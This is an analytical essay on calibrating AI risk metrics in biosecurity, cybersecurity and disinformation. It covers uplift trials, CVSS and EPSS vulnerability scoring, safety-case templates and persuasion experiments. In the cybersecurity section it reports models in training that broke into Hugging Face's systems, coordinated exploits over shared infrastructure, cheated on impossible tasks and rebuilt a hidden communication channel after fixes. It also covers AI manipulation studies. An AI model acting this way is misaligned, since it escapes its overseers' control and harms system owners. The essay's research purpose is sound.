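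Attackers can sometimes get round a bottleneck by hiring someone, choosing another method or trying again. Ackerman and colleagues avoided the term "biothreat chain" because their experts described feedback loops and alternative routes. A stepwise model that allows only one route tends to underestimate the danger.

### What an evaluator would have to set

Even a well-designed biological metric would need a baseline that matches the attacker's skill level. If a hypothetical model enabled 25% of novices to finish the laboratory workflow, its uplift ratio would be 3.8 against the measured baseline of 6.6%. Against the virologists' guess of 30%, the same model would appear to lower the success rate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise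 bad answers. If so, a baseline and uplift measured in novices would not apply to biology graduates. METR's account of the trial calls for pilot studies with experts, who are harder to recruit and whose success at new research is harder to define.

The comparison group's tools also matter. The novices in the small planning trial in *Beam Model Technical Report* used either Beam or another AI model, Kimi K3, and had no other source of information. That comparison makes sense for a developer deciding whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models already available, but it can't show how much either model adds to an internet search. If both had tripled people's scores, the difference between them would still have been zero. The report nevertheless concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The lack of a difference doesn't support that conclusion, though low scores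 in both groups might.

An evaluator who has results only from written tests also needs to discount them when estimating uplift in physical work. The two trials give a discount that is too uncertain to use. The uplift ratio of 3.5 is a gain of 2.5 over no effect, and the laboratory estimate of 1.42 is a gain of 0.42, or 17% as much. But the laboratory interval runs from a loss to a gain of 1.62, which is 65% as much, and the trials measured different tasks.

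A separate discount for each type of skill may make more sense than one for everything physical. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people use "tacit knowledge", know-how that is hard to put into words, for skills of very different difficulty. By their estimates, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. The laboratory trial gives their argument some support, since 55% of the internet group managed to grow cells, which the trial's designers had expected to be hard without a teacher.

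Laboratory results also need adjusting before anyone applies them to attackers. The trial's success rates are too high because it provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which many real plotters would struggle to get. Other differences could make the rates too low, though not necessarily by the same amount. An attacker might have more than eight weeks and be more determined. Many participants also used the models poorly, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped.

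The weights should reflect which steps stop people, and those steps can change. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. If such laboratories became widely available, manual skill would matter less and access to them would matter more. Such laboratories still need people, though. Staff built AutoDNA, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some equipment failures, and its demonstrations didn't involve living cells.

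All these settings go out of date as models improve. Four new leading models appeared during the laboratory trial. METR's account proposes running large trials about every six months and using benchmarks to monitor the models released in between. The proposal assumes developers can tighten safeguards if a trial finds a problem, so it doesn't suit open models.

Not every release needs a new trial. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models on biology benchmarks, but no distinct jump in ability. The safeguards changed more. An early version of the model, with OpenAI's separate biological filters turned off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. A calibrated score therefore has to specify the model, version and safeguards it applies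 to.

Between trials, evaluators could look for "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that track how much models help people in the laboratory. SecureBio adapted the term from vaccine research. Researchers would find where a model's advice misled trial participants, then test whether newer models make the same mistakes.

Rodriguez and colleagues did this for the choice of materials and method, and found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. As a rough estimate, if all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. If nothing else changed, the share completing the whole workflow would roughly double, from 5.2% to about 11%. These estimates are probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

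The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected 7% in a 2026 repeat of the trial and did not expect 11% until 2030. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as something for the future.

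## Calibration in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has the outcome data that biosecurity lacks. Security companies run sensors around the world that record attempted break-ins every day, so someone who predicts that hackers will exploit a particular software flaw this month can check the prediction next month. But these records rarely show whether an AI model helped the attackers, so evaluators can't use them directly to measure how dangerous a model is.

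### Severity and the chance of an attack

Every publicly catalogued software flaw has an identifier called a CVE. Most also have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, describe version 3.1 as the most widely accepted, with version 4 emerging. For a flaw that affects only the component containing it, version 3.1 uses these formulas:

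exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

score = exploitability + impact, capped at 10

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity (the attacker can alter data) and availability. CVSS adds its exploitability and impact ratings, whereas an estimate of expected damage would multiply the chance of an attack by the harm. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over a machine without a password scores 3.9 for exploitability and 5.9 for impact, for a total of 9.8. If an attack with the same impact instead requires physical access, an administrator's rights, an action by someone else and unusual conditions, exploitability falls to 0.1, about a thirtieth of what it was, but the total falls only to 6.0.

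The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) explains how the researchers fitted the third version. They used data on 192,035 flaws and 6.4 million records, each showing that someone had tried to exploit a particular flaw on a particular day. They described each flaw by 1,477 features, such as its age, the software's vendor and whether anyone had published attack code. A machine-learning program looked for combinations of features that tended to precede an attack within 30 days. The first version had used only 16 features and predicted a year ahead, which was of little use to people planning the next month's repairs.

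The fifth version of EPSS came out in June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports an accuracy score of 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would score 1. The developers also adjusted the model's probabilities to match observed frequencies more closely.

Many organisations treat severity as if it were risk and fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compared this rule with EPSS, using exploitation activity in the following 30 days:

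| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws fixed | Share of fixes that address an exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| EPSS, with a cut-off chosen for similar coverage | 6% | About the same | 47% |

The comparison covered about 239,000 flaws, so the severity rule would select about 121,000 and EPSS about 14,000. More recent figures on Empirical Security's website suggest that a stricter severity rule, fixing only flaws that score 9 or more, would reduce the work to 14.4% of flaws but cover only 40.4% of those that attackers exploit.

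The company sells services built on EPSS, so it has an interest in these results, but other researchers also found a weak link between severity and exploitation. Hellsten and colleagues cite a study of about 132,000 severity scores that found no clear correlation with EPSS. They also cite Koscinski and colleagues, who compared four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft flaws. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of every system, although this is more than the 0.5 expected from four random rankings.

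Koscinski and colleagues also found that only 19.9% of the flaws that attackers later exploited ever had an EPSS score above 0.5. The probabilities could still be accurate, because if 1,000 flaws each have a 2% chance of exploitation, about 20 will be exploited even though none scored above 0.5. A more serious problem, which recalibration can't fix, is that over 22% of the exploited flaws had no EPSS score before attackers used them.

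EPSS doesn't measure risk either. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) describes its scores as estimates of "threats, rather than true risks". *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that EPSS doesn't account for an organisation's own defences or the damage an attack would do. The sensors also record exploitation attempts, including those against decoy computers that contain nothing valuable.

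### Counting flaws in 2026

AI has made flaws much easier to find. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by 13 November, about twice the 48,150 that another tracker counted in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searching, so a doubling in new CVEs does not mean that the internet became twice as dangerous.

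*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report by VulnCheck, counts 495 flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of new CVEs rose 45% over the same period. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVEs fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023, and was still about 1.4% in November.

The 1.4% compares counts of exploited and new flaws from the same period. Many of the exploited flaws were published in earlier years, so the figure is not the share of new flaws that attackers exploit. According to VulnCheck (2026), attackers had exploited 1% of 2025's flaws by the end of that year. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, omits this ratio of counts because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of CVEs without making anyone less safe. Epoch AI (2026) gives the example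 of Linux, whose developers began issuing their own CVEs in February 2024 and assigned them to thousands of bug fixes.

The trackers also disagree about how fast exploitation is growing:

| Count of exploited flaws | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 10% over the previous six months |
| US government catalogue, analysed by Cisco Talos | 37% over the previous year |
| Google | 67% in the monthly average from 2025 to January–August 2026 |

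*Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports a 37% rise in exploited flaws and a 105% rise in published flaws. *Google* (Greig, 2026), an article for The Record, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's figure for the growth in exploited flaws as almost 100%, which would mean that exploitation had nearly kept pace with disclosure.

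Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each tracker counts. By the end of 2022, the EPSS developers had records of attempts on 12,243 flaws, while the US government's catalogue listed only 866. In a case from late 2026, VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a medical records program. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting newly numbered flaws in it within 24 hours and made more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days. None of those flaws appeared in the government's catalogue. But the attacks came from only 12 internet addresses, and the decoys contained no real patients' records. Depending on what it measures, a tracker could therefore record the same events as eight exploited flaws, more than 1,000 attacks, up to 12 attackers or no harm to patients.

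More discoveries can mean less harm if defenders make them first. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 5,087 findings from its AI-assisted searches that it had reported to software maintainers, who had fixed 629 of them. Each fix removes an opportunity for attackers, at least against users who install it, but attackers might independently find the flaws that remain. The number of findings is therefore a poor guide to harm without the number of repairs.

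Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted searches, or 1.3%, close to the share for flaws in general. This suggests that flaws found with AI aren't unusually attractive to attackers. The finding doesn't show that AI gives attackers little help, because they can also use AI to exploit flaws that people found.

### From puzzle challenges to real attacks

Evaluators test AI models on tasks that can be roughly ordered from puzzles to real systems. Tasks closer to the puzzle end are cheaper to run and easier to mark, but the tester has already done more of the work an attacker would have to do.

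| Rung | What the tester provides | What AI systems have done |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle challenges | A flaw that certainly exists and a clear sign of success | Reached the top 3% of a high-school contest in 2025 but solved nothing in a professional one |
| Attacks on known flaws | A known weakness to exploit | OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench |
| A whole network | A target and permission to attack it | An AI coding assistant working alone failed to get into any internal machine |
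| Unknown flaws in real software | The software, with no guarantee that it has a usable flaw | Astra found flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and attacked them |
| Real attacks | Nothing | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems |

The puzzles are usually "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player has to find a random string of characters hidden in a computer system. A player who knows that a solution exists will keep looking, while a criminal has to decide when to give up and try another target.

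These results can't show how well performance at one level of testing predicts performance at the next, because they come from different models tested in different years. We can't infer from the coding assistant's failure how Astra would do on the same network. Scores at the lower levels are also becoming less informative, because Astra has already scored 100% and the British AI Security Institute's hacking tasks are nearly too easy for the best models.

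To link the levels of testing, evaluators could give the same 20 models the same tools and time at every level, then check whether a model that gains ten points on puzzles also gets further into a network. This would be the trial-level test that medical researchers use for surrogate endpoints. Evaluators could run it almost to the highest level if the systems' owners gave permission.

The Hugging Face break-in, which began during a hacking evaluation, was unplanned evidence that some abilities measured in tests carry over to real systems. CSIS cites a timeline of the weeks before, when models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel. The break-in is a single incident, so it can't establish how often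 abilities carry over or which test scores would have predicted it.

Evidence about criminals is harder to interpret because investigators often see only the finished attack. Google reported finding an attacker with an exploit that it believes was developed with AI. The exploit targeted a previously unknown flaw, and the attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding it first. If so, a count of successful attacks would omit the exploit, even though it is evidence of a dangerous capability.

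### Skill tiers in a safety case

Nuclear operators and airlines write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for a developer arguing that a model can't do much to help hackers. It gives one of the clearest explanations of why a model's score on a test that is safe to run should be evidence of how dangerous the model is.

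Goemans and colleagues begin with a scenario made up of an attacker, a method and a target. Their main example is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer substitutes two sets of puzzles for this attack, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. Goemans and colleagues want evidence that failing the puzzles implies being unable to carry out the attack. The developer might show that both require the same steps, that puzzle scores predict success at an essential part of the attack, or that experts consider the puzzles a good substitute.

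The pass mark is based on human skill levels, which makes it a form of calibration. Goemans and colleagues sort attackers into seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. They define uplift as help that lets someone perform at a higher tier. The tier above the technical non-expert is the "apprentice", who has one to three years' professional experience.

Suppose that with only internet search, non-experts solve 10% of the puzzles and apprentices solve 30%. A model that raises non-experts to 25% would pass, and one that raises them to 35% would fail. Their uplift ratios would be 2.5 and 3.5, but the decision depends on the gap between the tiers. If apprentices solved only 15%, the first model would fail too.

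This scale is easier to interpret than a bare ratio, because "now performs like someone with two years' experience" describes a real group of people. It doesn't make scores comparable across domains, though, because two years' experience may be enough to break into a poorly defended company but not to produce a biological weapon. Even within hacking, the steps between tiers are uneven. A novice and a practitioner with up to ten years' experience both have a maximum budget of $1,000, whereas a well-resourced state may spend $10 million to $1 billion on one operation.

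Goemans and colleagues test the easiest dangerous scenarios first, reasoning that a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. This saves work only when the model fails the easy scenarios. OpenAI has classed Astra as Critical for hacking, so a developer can't argue that the model is unable to help with dangerous attacks and would have to show that safeguards or monitoring keep the risk acceptable. Ranking scenarios by difficulty could still help the developer decide which users need the tightest restrictions.

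The template includes ways the argument could fail, which its designers call "defeaters". A developer under commercial pressure might choose puzzles that its model does badly on. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the developer never tests for them. A state might also train the model further on a private collection of security flaws, making it more capable than it was in the test. Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders review the tasks and setting thresholds low enough to leave a safety margin.

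They also acknowledge that a tier measures an attacker's skill but not the number of attacks. If a model lets an apprentice run 50 break-ins at once without improving any of them, the apprentice stays in the same tier, though the damage could grow 50-fold.

### From benchmark scores to expected losses

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a loss model that includes both skill and volume and covers nine attack scenarios. For each scenario, the researchers used threat reports and past cases to estimate the risk with little or no use of AI. They then chose indicators, such as benchmark scores, and estimated how changes in them would affect each part of the risk.

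A simplified version with invented numbers shows how such a model works:

expected loss = attackers × attempts each × chance of success × loss per success

If 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed and each success costs $500,000, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups by a fifth, doubles the attempts each group makes and raises the success rate from 1% to 1.5%, the expected loss becomes 3.6 times as large, or $36 million, though the uplift ratio for success is only 1.5.

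Experts have to estimate how benchmark scores relate to those increases, because nobody has enough data to fit the relationship. The researchers refined their nine scenarios with four cybersecurity experts and had one expert review each baseline. For one scenario, nine experts took part in a Delphi study, in which participants give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. The researchers also tried using language models to produce more estimates, and one expert checked these for implausible values. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) also uses expert judgement to connect benchmarks with risk.

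Errors in such estimates compound. If each of the three increases in the example could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the loss could be anywhere from $4.5 million to $288 million. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and a more typical range would be $11 million to $120 million. But experts who read the same reports may all make the same mistake, and language models trained on those reports may repeat it, so agreement among estimators is weak evidence that they are right.

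Goemans and colleagues chose a verbal threshold, arguing that a numerical one would suggest a rigour that nobody can yet achieve. The objection is fair if a developer publishes only a single figure, such as "$36 million". But a loss model with ranges can show which estimate most affects the result, and in cybersecurity people can check some of the inputs. Insurers know what many attacks cost, and sensors can show whether attempts have doubled. The biosecurity forecasters had no comparable way to check their outbreak estimates.

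### Defenders and patching speed

A model that helps a hacker find a software flaw can also help a programmer fix it. CSIS reports that AI systems in a US government contest found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. A test that measures only the attacker's uplift would count the discoveries as dangerous and leave out the patches.

Whether an attacker's gain leads to more harm depends a lot on how fast people install patches. Suppose attackers need 30 days to build an attack after a flaw becomes public, and AI cuts this to five. The table shows the share of computers still vulnerable when the attack is ready, assuming people install the patch at a steady rate:

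| Time to patch half the computers | Vulnerable on day 30 | Vulnerable on day 5 | Increase due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 84% | 97% | 1.2 times |
| 5 days | 1.6% | 50% | 32 times |

Attackers gain the same 25 days in both rows, but slow defenders lose little because they were already exposed, while fast defenders lose most of their protection. If AI also cut the fast defenders' time from five days to one, only 3% of their computers would still be vulnerable on day 5, about twice the original share. An evaluator who knew only that attackers had become six times as fast couldn't determine which of these cases applied.

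Many organisations are closer to the slow case. Jacobs and colleagues cite research in which the median organisation fixed 15.5% of its open flaws each month. At that rate, fixing half of them would take about four months. A quarter of organisations fixed less than 6.6% a month and would need at least ten months.

Estimates of attackers' speed vary even more. Garrity gives a median of 80 days from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation in early 2026, down from 120 in 2025. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports that the security company Rapid7 found that most exploitation starts within days. Mandiant's average is minus seven days. These figures probably describe different sets of flaws, so an evaluator would need to choose the figure that matches the software and attackers in question. Patching can't prevent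 attacks that happen before a patch exists. In Garrity's data, about 23% of newly exploited flaws were under attack by the day of publication.

Patches can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Google's researchers think AI may be making this easier. Greig reports that an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven. The discovery endangered customers who had not installed the patch by then, though it protected the rest.

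Researchers disagree about whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Garrity thinks better access to advanced models is more likely to help defenders and considers the danger overhyped so far. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, also expects AI to make code harder to exploit eventually, but warns of greater risk while people strengthen existing software. The two views are compatible if new software becomes safer while old software stays unpatched, but they imply different policies for the next few years. Without data on repairs, neither a benchmark score nor an uplift ratio can show which side will gain more.

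### Recalibrating within cybersecurity

A metric can fail to transfer even from one kind of hacking to another. Hellsten and colleagues applied four scoring systems, including CVSS and EPSS, to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015. The systems disagreed strongly about which flaws to fix. (Some of the researchers work for Lockheed Martin, which makes one of the systems.) EPSS gave very low scores to flaws in substation equipment because ordinary criminals seldom attack equipment that is hard to make money from, though a hostile state may have other reasons to attack it.

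To make the scores more informative, Hellsten and colleagues converted the 30-day probability into one for a whole year:

yearly probability = 1 − (1 − 30-day probability)^(365 ÷ 30)

If the risk stays constant, a 1% probability of exploitation within 30 days under the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) becomes 11.5% over a year. This conversion changes the period but not the attackers represented in EPSS's training data. Because the outcome data mostly describe lower-tier attackers, calibration by attacker tier requires more than a different pass mark. To estimate the threat from states, an evaluator would need intelligence reports, past cases and expert judgement, much as in biosecurity.

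The outcome data would also need to record AI use. The EPSS developers could link millions of attempted attacks to features of the flaws because every record identifies the flaw. No comparable record identifies the AI model, if any, used to write the attack. Combining the misuse that AI companies can see in their own systems with the attacks that security companies can see would provide at least some usable examples, but it wouldn't cover open models running on private computers. Without such records, researchers have to infer AI use from timing. Epoch AI notes that reports of new flaws jumped around the time Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but other companies' tools and changes in reporting could explain part of the jump.

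Metrics fitted to attackers' behaviour go out of date as that behaviour changes. The third version of EPSS became slightly less accurate over two years. When the developers added malware data for version 4, the same probability threshold produced a different amount of work, according to Empirical Security's post *EPSS*. A company that fixed everything above a certain score therefore needed to check whether its staff could still keep up. EPSS can adapt between versions because the developers recalculate its scores every day. Hellsten and colleagues cite a study in which an average of 677 flaws changed score daily.

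A loss model for AI misuse would need similar updates to its figures for attackers and defenders. If an evaluator had set the time to exploitation at 120 days based on Garrity's 2025 data, it would have been 50% too high by mid-2026.

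## Calibration in disinformation

Disinformation produces at least as many events as cybercrime, and social media platforms log most of them, including individual views and shares. But the logs don't record whether anyone believed a post, and people disagree about which changes of belief count as harm. An evaluator can therefore have detailed data on a campaign but no outcome against which to calibrate a metric.

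### Persuasiveness and reach

Four quantities are easy to confuse: how convincing a text is, how many people see it, how far their beliefs move and for how long, and whether they act differently afterwards. Most experiments measure the immediate change in belief among people who have agreed to take part.

Suppose one article shifts its 10,000 readers by an average of 2 points on a 100-point attitude scale, and another shifts 5 million readers by an average of 0.2 points. Multiplying readers by average shift gives totals of 20,000 and 1,000,000 points. The second article has fifty times the total effect, but it would be rated a tenth as dangerous on persuasiveness alone.

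A better measure would also include how long the effect lasts:

total lasting shift = people who see it × average shift × share of the shift that remains

If 40% of the shift remains after a month among the 10,000 readers but only 10% among the 5 million, the totals fall to 8,000 and 100,000. The widely read article still has the larger effect, now by a factor of 12.5.

Even this total is only a rough guide to harm. It is the same whether 1,000 people each move by one point or ten people each move by 100. In an election, the ten larger shifts could matter more, because a one-point shift changes a vote only if the voter was almost undecided.

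Evaluators can also go wrong by asking people how persuasive a text seems. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that such impressions rarely correlate with changes of mind. They criticise OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on raters' impressions.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion, which involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation, lasting nine minutes on average, with a model instructed to change their mind. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

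Model size had a modest influence on persuasion. Across all the models, ten times as much training computation was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion. Among commercial models, which their developers had trained further in different ways, size didn't reliably predict persuasiveness. OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points in its August 2024 version and 11.8 points in its March 2025 version, although the two were thought to be about the same size. GPT-4.5, thought to be much larger, moved them by 10.5 points.

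Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

These results make it hard to give a model a single persuasion score. An evaluator who used only the basic instruction would underestimate how persuasive a propagandist could make the same model. Further training can also change the score a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model that moved people by about 6 points and had it write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. Another model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect to about 9 points, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

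Persuasiveness also depends on format. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the gap was 52%. A test that uses articles will therefore underestimate how persuasive a chatbot is, while one that uses conversations will overestimate the persuasiveness of a fake news site.

### From one topic or country to another

If test results don't transfer between topics within persuasion, they are unlikely to transfer between persuasion and virology. The most direct check of this is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), which reports nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements.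 Some discussed it with the model, which was secretly arguing for one side, while the others read cards with one-sided arguments.

The table covers people who began on the opposite side, and compares the cards with a model told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear:

| Topic | Switched sides after reading the cards | Switched sides after talking to the model | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
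| Public policy | 31% | 49% | 2.1 |
| Finance | 35% | 65% | 3.4 |
| Health | 46% | 55% | 1.4 |

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that no topic strongly predicted the others. Someone who had tested only finance would have greatly overestimated the model's advantage in health.

Part of the difference may come from the cards, though. After talking to the model, more people switched on health than on public policy, but health has the lower odds ratio because its cards were so persuasive by themselves. This is the baseline problem within a single project. Akbulut and colleagues presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group and the policy cards as summaries of search results, and people may have trusted the reviews more. The ranking might have been different if every topic had used the same kind of card.

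People in India also differed significantly from people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Britain and the United States did not differ significantly from each other in most comparisons. In health and public policy, Indian participants strengthened their existing beliefs less often but were more likely to sign up for something or give money. An evaluator therefore needs a separate baseline for India. The comparisons don't show that the model was more or less effective there, because they include the people who read cards.

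Counting a model's manipulative tactics automatically would be cheaper than testing it on human participants. In the public policy studies, the model used such tactics in 30% of its replies when told to and in 9% when given only a hidden goal, but the two versions were about equally successful. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change of belief, perhaps because the model used them when someone was already resisting.

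### From opinions to actions

A propagandist usually wants people to do something, such as vote, protest or stay at home. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that change opinions also change behaviour. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address.

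The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the versions that changed opinions the most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Both are below 0.25, the lenient minimum that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest for a valid proxy.

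With so few combinations, the evidence against a link is weak. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could be as high as 0.5 across the 15 combinations and almost 0.8 across the eight strategies. The signatures the strategies produced also ranged only from 16 to 24 points, which left little variation to predict.

Other results do suggest that changing minds and prompting action work differently. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. A metric calibrated on opinions would therefore miss a campaign that gets existing supporters to act, for instance by attending a rally. But signing a petition is easy, so the results may not carry over to actions that take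 more effort.

### From paid conversations to ordinary use

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people for their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion by a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some people's assistant argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Everyone else used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, as in a typical survey experiment.

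The effects below are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The middle row comes from a side experiment on a different topic.

| Setting | Topic | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| One openly persuasive conversation | Basic income | 0.36 |
| A conversation on a set topic with a chatbot that quietly favours one side | Social media | 0.17 |
| Eight weeks of ordinary use, with covert arguments | Basic income | 0.034 |

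The survey-style test predicted an effect about ten times too large. Velez and colleagues stress that persuasive conversations rarely arise on their own. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert version had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, and the share reached 60% by the end.

The people who saw no mention explain only a small part of the gap. If the 60% who saw one had each moved by 0.36, as people did after an open conversation, the average would have been 0.22, not 0.034. Assuming that those who saw no mention didn't move, those who saw one moved by about 0.06, a sixth as much as after an open conversation. A passing remark is much weaker than a debate, and some of its effect may have faded before the final survey. An evaluator would therefore need to record how much persuasion each person received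 as well as how many people received any.

The open conversation shifted support for a monthly payment of $1,500 among 21 in every 100 people, while the covert version shifted it among one in every 100. For a company with a million users, that would be 210,000 people compared with 10,000. The lower figure is very uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 16,000 people moving in the direction opposite to the one intended to 37,000 moving in the intended direction.

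Dividing every survey result by ten would be a mistake, because that discount comes from one issue, three American states and a chatbot that had to avoid suspicion. A company that lobbied its users openly might get closer to the survey result, but it would risk a public backlash. A fake news site would need a different discount.

Cost per persuaded voter is one way to combine persuasiveness with exposure. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements or a video of a human advocate. After adding the cost of getting voters' attention, they estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for chatbots and $100 for ordinary campaigning. On these figures, $1 million would persuade 10,000 voters by ordinary methods and roughly 13,500 to 20,800 with chatbots. The chatbot estimate assumes the campaign can find enough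 people willing to talk to one, and Chen and colleagues considered finding them the main obstacle in 2025.

### Measured effects of real campaigns

Researchers can't run a covert foreign campaign as an experiment, but they can study one afterwards. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 presidential election and collected the posts that appeared in their feeds. The Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, was running accounts that posed as Americans.

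They estimate that about 32 million Americans could have seen its posts, but exposure was very uneven. About 15 people, or 1% of the users studied, accounted for 70% of it. The least exposed 90% accounted for 2%, or about ten posts each over eight months. In the last month, the average user's feed contained 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to support Donald Trump, received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents.

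Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinions, perceived polarisation or votes. But exposure was not random, and a few heavily exposed people drove the estimates. For all but one of the 18 measures of opinion and polarisation, the study could rule out an association larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.034, and the study could easily have missed an effect of that size. It is therefore good evidence against a large effect of the Twitter campaign, but not against a small one.

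A small effect could still matter in a close election. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 percentage points. In 95% of the simulations that Eady and colleagues ran, the Russian posts added less than 0.7 points to Trump's vote, and the central estimate was slightly negative. A one-point shift like the one in the chatbot experiment would reverse such a result if it reached every voter. But Velez and colleagues deliberately chose an issue on which people are easier to persuade than they are in a presidential election.

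Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, also provide direct evidence of what AI did for a working propaganda site. They compared DC Weekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, before and after it adopted AI. Until September 2023 the site copied articles from other sites almost word for word. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a political slant, and some articles went online with parts of the instructions still attached.

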